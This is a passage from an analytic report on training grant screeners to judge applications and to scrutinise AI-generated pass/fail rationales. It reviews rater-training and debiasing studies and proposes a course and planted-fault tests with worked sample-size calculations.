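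The size of the gain depends on how researchers define accuracy. Roch and colleagues found the largest improvements in behavioural accuracy, which is how well raters register what the person did, and in differential accuracy, which is how closely their scores rise and fall with the reference scores. Suppose three applications have reference scores of 2, 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a rater gives them 3, 4 and 6. She scores each application one point too high, but her differential accuracy is perfect because the gaps between her scores match the gaps between the reference scores.

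Differential accuracy is therefore similar to d', since neither depends on how strict a rater is overall. This makes the result encouraging for screening, though these raters learned to tell good performances from bad ones and were not asked to judge advice.

Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training made no significant difference. A trial of that size could have missed a moderate benefit, and the surgeons may already have agreed on what a good knot looks like. A foundation's screeners probably start with less agreement, especially if some of them are students.

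### Warning raters about typical errors

Trainers used to teach raters about common errors and tell them to avoid them. These errors included leniency, which is giving scores that are too high, and halo, which is letting a general impression of a person influence the scores for separate qualities. Raters who had this training often gave lower scores, or scores that varied more from one quality to the next, and many researchers assumed that their ratings had also become more accurate.

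Researchers rarely checked whether training that reduced rating errors also made ratings more accurate. Borman tested a programme already known to reduce such errors and found that it reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Bernardin and Pence reported a worse outcome in 1980, in a paper subtitled "Creating new response sets and decreasing accuracy". A response set is a habit of answering in a certain pattern regardless of the case.

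A habit of distrusting similar scores can make ratings worse because similar scores are sometimes correct. A well-run project may have a sound budget, a clear plan and satisfied users because the same competent person is in charge, so its scores ought to be similar. A rater with this habit may mark down the plan just to make the scores differ, which reduces the halo in her ratings but makes her score for the plan wrong.

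In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Her accuracy training was close to frame-of-reference training: it familiarised raters with the scale and directed their attention to the behaviour they would score.

Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced the halo effect but didn't reduce leniency or improve accuracy. People given both kinds of training rated less accurately than those given only accuracy training, so the error training seems to have undone some of the benefit. Each group had only about 27 people, so that last result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

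Pulakos attributes the difference to where each kind of training directs raters' attention. She cites experiments in which people heard a different list of digits in each ear and tapped the desk whenever they heard a letter. They caught about 80% of the letters in the ear they were attending to and about 23% in the other. A rater who is monitoring her own pattern of scores has less attention for the person she is scoring.

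A course that mainly makes people suspicious of AI is much like error training. An evaluator can follow the advice "Don't trust it too much" by rejecting more recommendations, without looking harder at any application. The Estonian pupils who rejected more right answers after reading about ChatGPT's faults may have done that. An organisation that judges its course by counting overrides would repeat the early trainers' mistake of measuring halo instead of accuracy.

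The parallel is imperfect because the warnings in error training were about people's own habits, while those in AI courses are about somebody else's product, which may really be faulty. Still, Pulakos's combined group is a reason not to assume that adding a general warning to useful practice is harmless.

### Training against cognitive biases

Psychologists have also tried to train people out of particular reasoning biases. The most relevant here is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A screener who has just read a "fail" recommendation may look for weaknesses in the application and find some, as she would in almost any application.

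*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of teaching people about such biases. One was a 30-minute video that defined each bias, gave examples and suggested remedies. The other was a computer game of about an hour in which players investigated a mystery and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. Players then learned how biased they had been, and they also got practice problems with immediate feedback.

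The first experiment covered confirmation bias and two other biases, and 243 people completed the laboratory session. The second had 238 participants and covered three different biases, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first number or idea one encounters). The table shows how far participants' bias scores fell from their level before training.

| | Straight after training | 8 or 12 weeks later |
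|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations immediately after training and by 0.58 eight weeks later. The video reduced it by 0.38 and then 0.26. Bias also fell on kinds of problems the game had not covered. Half the players in the first experiment played only one of the game's three levels, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and those who finished.

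People who watched the video improved more at recognising biases than people who played the game. In the first experiment, the viewers' test scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the players' scores rose from 36 to 59. But the players' own bias fell by more than twice as much as the viewers'. An organisation that judges courses by a quiz on recognising biases could easily choose the one that reduces bias less.

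These reductions probably overstate what training achieves. Everyone got either the game or the video, so there was no untrained group, and some people may have improved because they were taking a similar test again. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 randomised trials with students for *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. In the 41 studies they pooled, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with a control group, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. They rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods.

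They also doubt that the learning carries over to decisions outside the classroom. Their post about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, reports that games worked better than lectures but that confirmation bias was hard to reduce, which doesn't fit well with the results from the game.

### A test that students did not know was a test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, looked for an effect on a decision that nobody had connected with the training. Graduate business students in Paris played the first of the two games, and at some point solved a case in one of their ordinary classes. They had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and another showed races without failures. Only a student who compared the two would see that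 the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. (The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.)

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The abstract describes this as a 29% reduction, but a drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is a reduction of about 19%. Students chose their own training dates, so the groups were not random, but the difference also appeared among students who trained within a day before or after the case.

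How long the effect lasted is less clear. The share of students who chose to race was 56.8% among those trained up to 11 days earlier and 63.2% among those trained 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant weakening of the effect over time. But the second group had only 57 students, and the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students could be due to chance.

Withdrawing was also the right answer for everybody, so a student who had only become more cautious would have done well. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by showing that students' confidence in their decision didn't explain the effect, which helps a little, but people can be confident about a cautious choice. In their written answers, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid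 no more attention to temperature, the key fact in the case. They may have stopped building a case for racing without examining the evidence any better.

A fairer test would include a second case in which racing was the right choice.

Professionals also seem able to learn from this training. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to a group of master's students and to over half of one European country's national risk analysts, who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism. The session explained biases and used the racing case as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, and the analysts showed less of it than the students both before and after training, even on questions outside their field. The study again had no untrained group, and it measured bias only before and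 after a single session.

The researchers also asked people how biased they thought they were compared with others. The answers were unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed, and the people who became more modest about themselves did not reduce their confirmation bias any more than the rest. Humility is therefore a poor sign of whether evaluators check things.

### Whose taste the reference scores express

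Frame-of-reference training on a subjective criterion can't use problems with right answers, as training against confirmation bias can. An obvious objection is that if the reference score for "good enough to deserve a review" is just the opinion of the foundation's senior staff, the training teaches screeners to agree with senior staff, and researchers then call that agreement accuracy.

The foundation is entitled to some of its preferences. It may choose to spend its money on services that patients already use rather than on clever prototypes, and a screener's preference for prototypes doesn't show that this choice is wrong. Without training, she would apply her own preference, and an applicant's chances would depend on which screener read the application.

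But deciding whether a project deserves a reviewer's time depends partly on predicting whether it might work, and senior staff can all be wrong about that in the same direction. Training that makes screeners agree with them will then spread the mistake.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Treat each score as the sum of the project's real promise, a taste that all screeners share and a quirk of the individual screener, with the three unrelated to one another. If *n* screeners score a project and the foundation averages their scores, the correlation between that average and real promise is:

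r = 1 / √(1 + t + q/n)

Here *t* is the variance of the shared taste and *q* the variance of the individual quirks, both measured against the variance of real promise. Averaging shrinks the quirks and leaves the shared taste untouched. Suppose untrained screeners have no shared taste and large quirks (t = 0, q = 3). Any two of them correlate at 0.25, about the level that Yusuf found among British grant reviewers. Suppose training cuts the quirks to q = 1 but gives everyone some of the panel's taste (t = 0.5). The correlation between two screeners rises to 0.60. Their correlation with real promise changes like this:

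| Screeners per project | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever training replaces raters' individual quirks with a shared taste. Agreement more than doubles in every row, including the one where decisions get worse. An organisation that has one or two people read each application, as MIT Solve does, has the most to gain from training them, while one that averages many independent opinions could make worse decisions if training makes those opinions alike.

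The loss would probably be greatest for unusual ideas. Senior staff set reference scores on past applications, and an unusual project has no close match among them. A screener who gives such a project a 5 when everyone else gives it a 2 may have misunderstood the scale, or she may know something about rural clinics that the others don't. If the trainer treats every gap as the screener's mistake, the group will never find out which. Discussing the gaps is the part of the method that could protect unusual ideas, provided that the group can sometimes overrule the reference score.

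*Time To Change the Bathwater* (Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues, 2016) describes how some well-known companies abolished performance ratings in response to dissatisfaction with them. A foundation that has to turn away half its applicants can't do that, because it will always apply some standard. If the standard is written down with worked examples, people can at least see it and object to it.

### Raters who also have an AI's opinion

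The raters in Borman's and Pulakos's experiments watched a performance and scored it without being shown a verdict and written reasons for it. The tests of bias training didn't include AI advice either. It is still unknown whether either kind of training would help a screener resist a faulty rationale and still accept a sound one.

There is some reason for optimism, because a screener who has practised on twenty applications has something to compare the rationale with. People lacked this in many of the experiments where explanations misled them. If she has learned that 400 patients is a lot at this stage, she is more likely to notice when a rationale doesn't mention them.

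The training could also backfire. A foundation that writes a clear standard for its screeners will probably put the same standard in the model's prompt. The model's rationale will then contain phrases a screener learned in training, such as "no believable way to reach more users". Even where the model has misread the plan, this familiar wording may make the rationale sound to her like a correct application of the standard, and she could check it less as a result.

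The rationale also has the same effect as the shared taste in the model above. Every screener who opens the application sees the same rationale, and if it sways them all, they will agree more with one another whether or not the verdict is right. If a foundation trained its screeners, gave them AI rationales and then measured agreement, it would find that agreement had risen, but it could not tell whether the screeners had learned the standard or had all followed the AI.

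## What a course could contain and how to test it

Organisations in the EU that use AI already have a legal duty to do something about training. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act used to require every organisation that supplies or uses AI systems to ensure that its staff were AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026, partly to reduce the burden on smaller enterprises. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

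The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that filters job applications or marks students' work. A system used in a foundation's grant competition probably falls outside this class. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

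The Omnibus postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between suppliers and users, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. Awareness is also a low standard, since the Berlin engineering students who followed a faulty diagnostic aid had all been warned. A foundation could probably satisfy Article 4 with a slide show that changes nobody's decisions, so it needs its own test of whether a course works.

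### Three published courses

The shortest course is a 30-minute workshop at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Stephenson, Daum and colleagues taught it to residents (doctors training in a specialty) and describe it in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). It replaced one session of a journal club in which residents learn to appraise research.

The facilitator spends two minutes on why the subject matters and eight on errors, bias and how to write prompts. Residents then have ten minutes to ask a chatbot of their choice about a fictional patient and compare answers in groups of two or three. The answers often differ, and residents notice that it isn't obvious which is right. After this exercise, the facilitator spends eight minutes teaching a method for appraising the answers. Residents learn to rephrase the question, ask the model about its uncertainty, check its claims against guidelines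 and published research, and consider whether the advice suits this patient. The last two minutes cover checking more thoroughly when a mistake could do more harm.

Checking against outside sources is the best-supported part of this method. The workshop also encourages residents to ask the model to justify its recommendation. This is riskier, because the management consultants who tried it with GPT-4 mostly got more arguments for the same conclusion.

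The researchers evaluated the workshop with anonymous surveys just before and just after it. The share of respondents who felt confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. But 28 of the 72 eligible residents did not answer the second survey, and the researchers could not match individual residents' answers across the two surveys. They also didn't give residents a faulty recommendation to see who would catch it. If the workshop raised confidence without raising skill, residents might check AI output less than before. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim that the workshop caused the changes.

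The game by Fan and colleagues, in which players act as a language model in training, had a better evaluation because it measured behaviour. Players get a short lesson after each answer, for example on why models invent facts, and can ask an AI tutor questions. Among people who agreed to pay, players offered more to the charity than the comparison group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This may mean that players learned to tell the requests apart as well as to refuse. But the game reduced the number of people who agreed to pay, so the players who still paid may have been different sorts of people from those who paid in the comparison group.

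The third course taught people to judge research papers, and its test is the most useful model for a foundation. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Everyone reviewed the same three papers, several months apart, and the researchers had put nine major errors into each.

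After the training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later, this advantage had disappeared. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, against 76%). Every paper had nine major errors, so rejection was always reasonable, and the trial can't show whether the training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them harsher. Including a sound paper among the three would have helped to distinguish these effects.

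Untrained reviewers miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report that the 607 reviewers found an average of only 2.58 major errors in the first paper. They noticed biased randomisation most often, but more than 60% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed even that.

Later research on training reviewers is no more encouraging. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies, two of which included grant reviewers. It concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how complete the papers' reporting was.

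### A course for screeners

The following plan would take the foundation's screeners about four hours, plus a refresher before each later round. Nobody has tested the whole plan. Decent evidence from other settings supports some parts, and others are conjecture.

Screeners would spend the first 45 minutes in frame-of-reference training, using past applications to agree on what each criterion means. This part has the strongest evidence, though none of it comes from people who also had AI advice. It would help to include a few unusual projects among the examples and to let the group overrule a reference score when someone makes a good argument against it.

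For the next 45 minutes, screeners would score new applications alone. Before seeing any AI recommendation, they would write down a provisional decision and the two or three facts most important to it. They would then see the recommendation and decide again. Some research on doctors supports judging first, but it does not reliably stop people from abandoning a good answer. Writing down the facts is this plan's own addition, meant to help screeners notice omissions.

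Screeners would then spend 45 minutes taking rationales apart claim by claim. The trainer would first explain how the software produced them, including the instruction to be strict and the cut-off. Screeners would then divide a rationale into separate claims and decide what to do with each. For the "fail" on the text-message service, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the rationale | What the screener does with it |
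|---|---|
| There is little evidence that clinics want the service | Looks for clinics and users in the application, and finds 400 patients |
| The plan for growth is vague | Reads the plan and compares it with plans in applications she has passed |
| A reviewer's time would be better spent elsewhere | Sets it aside, because it only restates the verdict |

Finally, she would go back to her own list and look for anything the rationale left out.

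Some evidence suggests that people can use a rationale well when they can check its steps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved problems from the American law school admission test with help from an AI. They solved 27.5% of the problems the AI got wrong when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when a language model's explanation came with the answer. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the correct answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%). However, *Explaining Too Much?* used similar problems and found no gain in scores from a summary of the model's reasoning. Logic problems are also easier to check than claims about quality. Practice in dissecting rationales might make screeners better at judging applications, but this is conjecture.

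In a 20-minute demonstration for the group, the trainer would pick an application and ask the model for the strongest case for "pass", then the strongest case for "fail". This would show screeners how little a persuasive rationale proves, but nobody seems to have tested whether watching such a demonstration changes how people behave afterwards.

There is also a reason not to make this exercise part of everyday screening. When Palta and colleagues showed people arguments both for and against an answer, average ratings fell on 44% of the items and rose on only 11% to 13%. A screener who reads two polished cases may think less of a good application than she would have without them. The trainer should therefore finish by having the group check which claims on either side are true.

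The longest part, at 85 minutes, would be practice at finding planted errors. Screeners would work through about twenty short cases, some with sound rationales and some with one error, and learn after each case whether there was an error and where. Some rationales of each kind, "pass" and "fail", should contain errors, since the Berlin students became watchful only about the kind of failure they had seen in training.

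Feedback seems to be essential. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers add that people seldom get such prompt, clear feedback outside a laboratory. Screeners almost never get it on questions of quality, so the course has to supply it.

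The form of the feedback probably matters too. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of training, mentoring and feedback for journal reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials. In the feedback trials, reviewers received the editor's rating of their review. A reviewer can learn from a low rating that she did badly, but not what she missed. If the trainer has planted the errors, he can point to the sentence that contains each one she missed.

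Medical educators have already built practice material of this kind. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers put ten errors into each of five published papers, chosen to match the topics in the curriculum. The first and last papers were randomised trials, so that the researchers could fairly compare results from the beginning and end. A foundation could likewise start and finish its practice with similar applications.

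Trainers may also want to teach the typical mistakes of the foundation's own model. An earlier attempt to teach people a language model's error patterns did not make them more accurate, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigates why. A pattern is worth teaching only if it covers many cases and the model is wrong unusually often on them, because people can't remember dozens of rare exceptions. For example, it might be worth teaching that the model misses evidence in appendices, but not that it once confused two districts in Malawi.

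Screeners would take the 45-minute refresher before each new screening round, with new applications and new faults. The reason to include it is that the BMJ reviewers lost their advantage, but we can only guess how often screeners would need a refresher or whether it would restore what they had lost.

### Testing with planted faults

To find out whether the course works, the foundation could train a random half of its screeners before a test and the other half afterwards. The second half would serve as the comparison group. The test would use past applications, so that no applicant's chances depend on it. Both groups should know that some of the rationales contain faults, because telling only one group would make that group more suspicious.

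When a criterion is subjective, testers can't say which verdict is right, but they can plant faults in a rationale that are errors regardless of taste.

| Planted fault | Example for the text-message service | Why it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| An invented fact | "The service has not yet enrolled any patients" | The application reports 400 |
| The wrong criterion | A "fail" for not running on technology, because the budget is thin | A thin budget has no bearing on whether the project runs on technology |
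| A reason that fits any application | "The team may meet obstacles as it grows" | It is true of every project, so it can't justify failing this one |

Generic reasons are the hardest to plant well, because people may disagree about how generic a sentence is. Testers can paste the sentence into the rationales for several other applications, including strong ones, and ask experienced staff whether it is equally true of them. If it is, the sentence is not a reason to treat this application differently.

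Every rationale needs two versions, one sound and one faulty, that are otherwise identical. Staff first check each claim in the sound version against the application, then alter one sentence to make the faulty version. Each screener sees one version of each case, chosen at random, so about half of the rationales she reads are sound. She passes or fails the application, and separately marks any sentence she thinks is faulty and says why. The second task matters because a screener who spots an invented fact may still fail the application for a good reason of her own, so her decision alone doesn't show whether she found the fault.

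Testers would count a fault as caught only if an evaluator marks the right sentence for the right reason. They would count a false alarm if she marks anything in a sound version of a rationale as a factual error, an irrelevance or a generic reason, but not if she only disagrees with a judgment. These two rates give d'. For example, a group that catches 60% of the faults and raises false alarms on 20% of the sound rationales has a d' of about 1.1.

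The test is better for measuring groups than individuals. If one screener with those rates judged ten sound and ten faulty rationales, the margin of error on her d' would be roughly ±1.2, which is larger than the score itself. If a foundation used that result to decide who may screen applications, its choice would depend largely on luck.

Planted faults also leave out much of what can go wrong. Omissions are especially hard to plant, because deciding which facts are important usually takes judgment. Testers could plant an omission where the written criterion names the missing fact, for example if it requires screeners to consider current users. They should also use real mistakes that staff have found in the model's past rationales, since planted ones may be easier to spot.

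### Testing how far a rationale sways people

In the second test, which needs no faults, testers ask the model for two rationales for each application, one arguing for "pass" and one for "fail". Staff delete any false claims, so that both rationales are accurate, though possibly incomplete, and make them similar in length. Each screener then sees one of the two rationales for each application, again chosen at random.

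A coin toss decides which rationale a screener sees, so the direction of the advice contains no information about the application's merit. If the pass rate is much higher with one version than with the other, applicants' chances depend on the coin. The difference between the two pass rates measures the sway of the rationales. Suppose the results were these:

| | Passed with a rationale for "pass" | Passed with a rationale for "fail" | Sway | Average pass rate |
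|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained screeners | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 62.5% |
| Trained screeners | 72% | 57% | 15 points | 64.5% |

In this invented example, training reduces the sway by 20 points. The average pass rate hardly changes, so the trained screeners have not just become stricter or more lenient.

A course could borrow from Palta and colleagues' experiment, in which each person rated a given question with only one version of a given kind of argument. Before the main study, four people compared arguments from four models and found GPT-4o's the most convincing, but said the choice was hard because the arguments were so similar. A foundation should simply use the model its screeners will work with. Palta and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings less when an answer had seemed plausible to begin with, so applications on which experienced staff disagree are likely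 to reveal more than obvious passes.

Some criticisms are right, so less sway is not always better. A screener who ignored every rationale would show no sway but would gain nothing from the advice. The planted faults partly guard against this, because screeners have to read the rationales to find them. Testers could also add a few applications that have a serious but easily missed problem, such as a budget that counts the same grant twice, and pair each with a rationale that correctly identifies it. Trained screeners should act on those criticisms at least as often as untrained ones.

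This test takes many judgments, because it compares two differences. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when training has no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With those standards, the number of judgments needed in each of the four cells of the experiment is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / D²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two standards. Each *p* is the pass rate in one cell, Σ means the sum over all four cells, and *D* is the fall in sway the testers hope to detect. The four values of p(1 − p) are 0.160, 0.248, 0.202 and 0.245, which add up to about 0.854. Dividing by 0.20² and multiplying by 7.85 gives roughly 170 judgments per cell, or about 680 in all. To detect a fall of 10 points, the testers would need about four times as many.

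The formula treats every judgment as independent, but judgments by the same person are related. One screener may be unusually easy to persuade, and all her decisions will reflect it. A common correction multiplies the number by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of judgments each person makes in a cell and ρ is the correlation between them. If each screener judges 20 applications, ten with each kind of rationale, and the correlation is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.9, to about 320 per cell. That means 32 trained and 32 untrained screeners. (The correction may be too severe, because a screener who is generally lenient raises both of her pass rates equally, and this cancels out in the subtraction.)

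A small foundation can't run this test alone. With ten trained and ten untrained screeners, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 points or more, which is larger than the entire sway in the example. A null result would therefore be little evidence that the course doesn't work. Several funders could run the same test on a shared set of past applications and pool their results, as long as their criteria were similar enough. A larger organisation could recruit enough people by itself, as MIT Solve had 228 participants in a single experiment.

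A larger trial should also test which part of the course is effective. The comparison group could take the first 45 minutes, on the meaning of the criteria, and spend the remaining time scoring ordinary applications without AI. If this group did as well as the group that took the full course, the organisation could drop the AI material and avoid most of the preparation.

### Cost, fading effects and new models

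Most of the cost is people's time. If the foundation has 20 screeners and each spends four hours on the course, that comes to 80 hours. Senior staff might need another 40 to agree on reference scores, check the sound rationales and plant the faults. A language model can draft faulty versions for almost no money, but a person still has to confirm that each contains exactly one fault.

Those 120 hours are a lot compared with the screening itself. If two people each spent two and a half minutes on each of the 2,200 applications in a competition the size of MIT Solve's, the screening would take about 183 hours. Adding the 120 hours to the screening instead would give each person just over four minutes per application. Nobody seems to have compared training with extra reading time, and an organisation should want to see that comparison before it pays for a course. A foundation with the same screeners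 every year can count the training time against several rounds. One that recruits students for a single afternoon would do better to build the help into the software, for instance by linking each claim in a rationale to the relevant page.

Refreshers would add 15 hours per round for 20 people. To learn whether they are needed, the foundation should test screeners on the day of the course and again shortly before the next round. The later test needs a second set of applications, because screeners will remember the first set. If trained screeners still do better than a comparison group that has not yet had the course, the refresher can wait. This comparison requires leaving some screeners untrained for longer, so the foundation has to choose between training everyone promptly and finding out how long the effects of training last.

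Course material about the model will also go out of date. During the six months of the Mayo Clinic workshops, Stephenson and colleagues noticed that answers from OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool they used in the discussion, seemed to become more consistent and closer to guidelines. That was good for doctors, but it made convincing examples of failure harder to find. They suggest using cases where the risks and benefits are finely balanced, since answers to those still vary. Most of a foundation's borderline applications are similarly balanced.

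The foundation could keep about 30 past applications and run them through the software each time the supplier changes the model. Staff would look for mistakes that have disappeared and for new ones, then replace the examples that no longer apply. The material on what the criteria mean would not need to change, because it depends on what the foundation wants to fund.

As models improve, faulty rationales should also become rarer than they are in the practice set. If half the rationales in training contain a fault but only one in twenty does at work, a screener who challenges them as often as she did in training will challenge a lot of sound advice. The trainer could end with a set in which faults are as rare as in real use, and tell screeners how rare that is. At one in twenty, a screener with forty applications a week would see about two faulty rationales in that time, so testers would need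 a much longer set to measure how many she catches.
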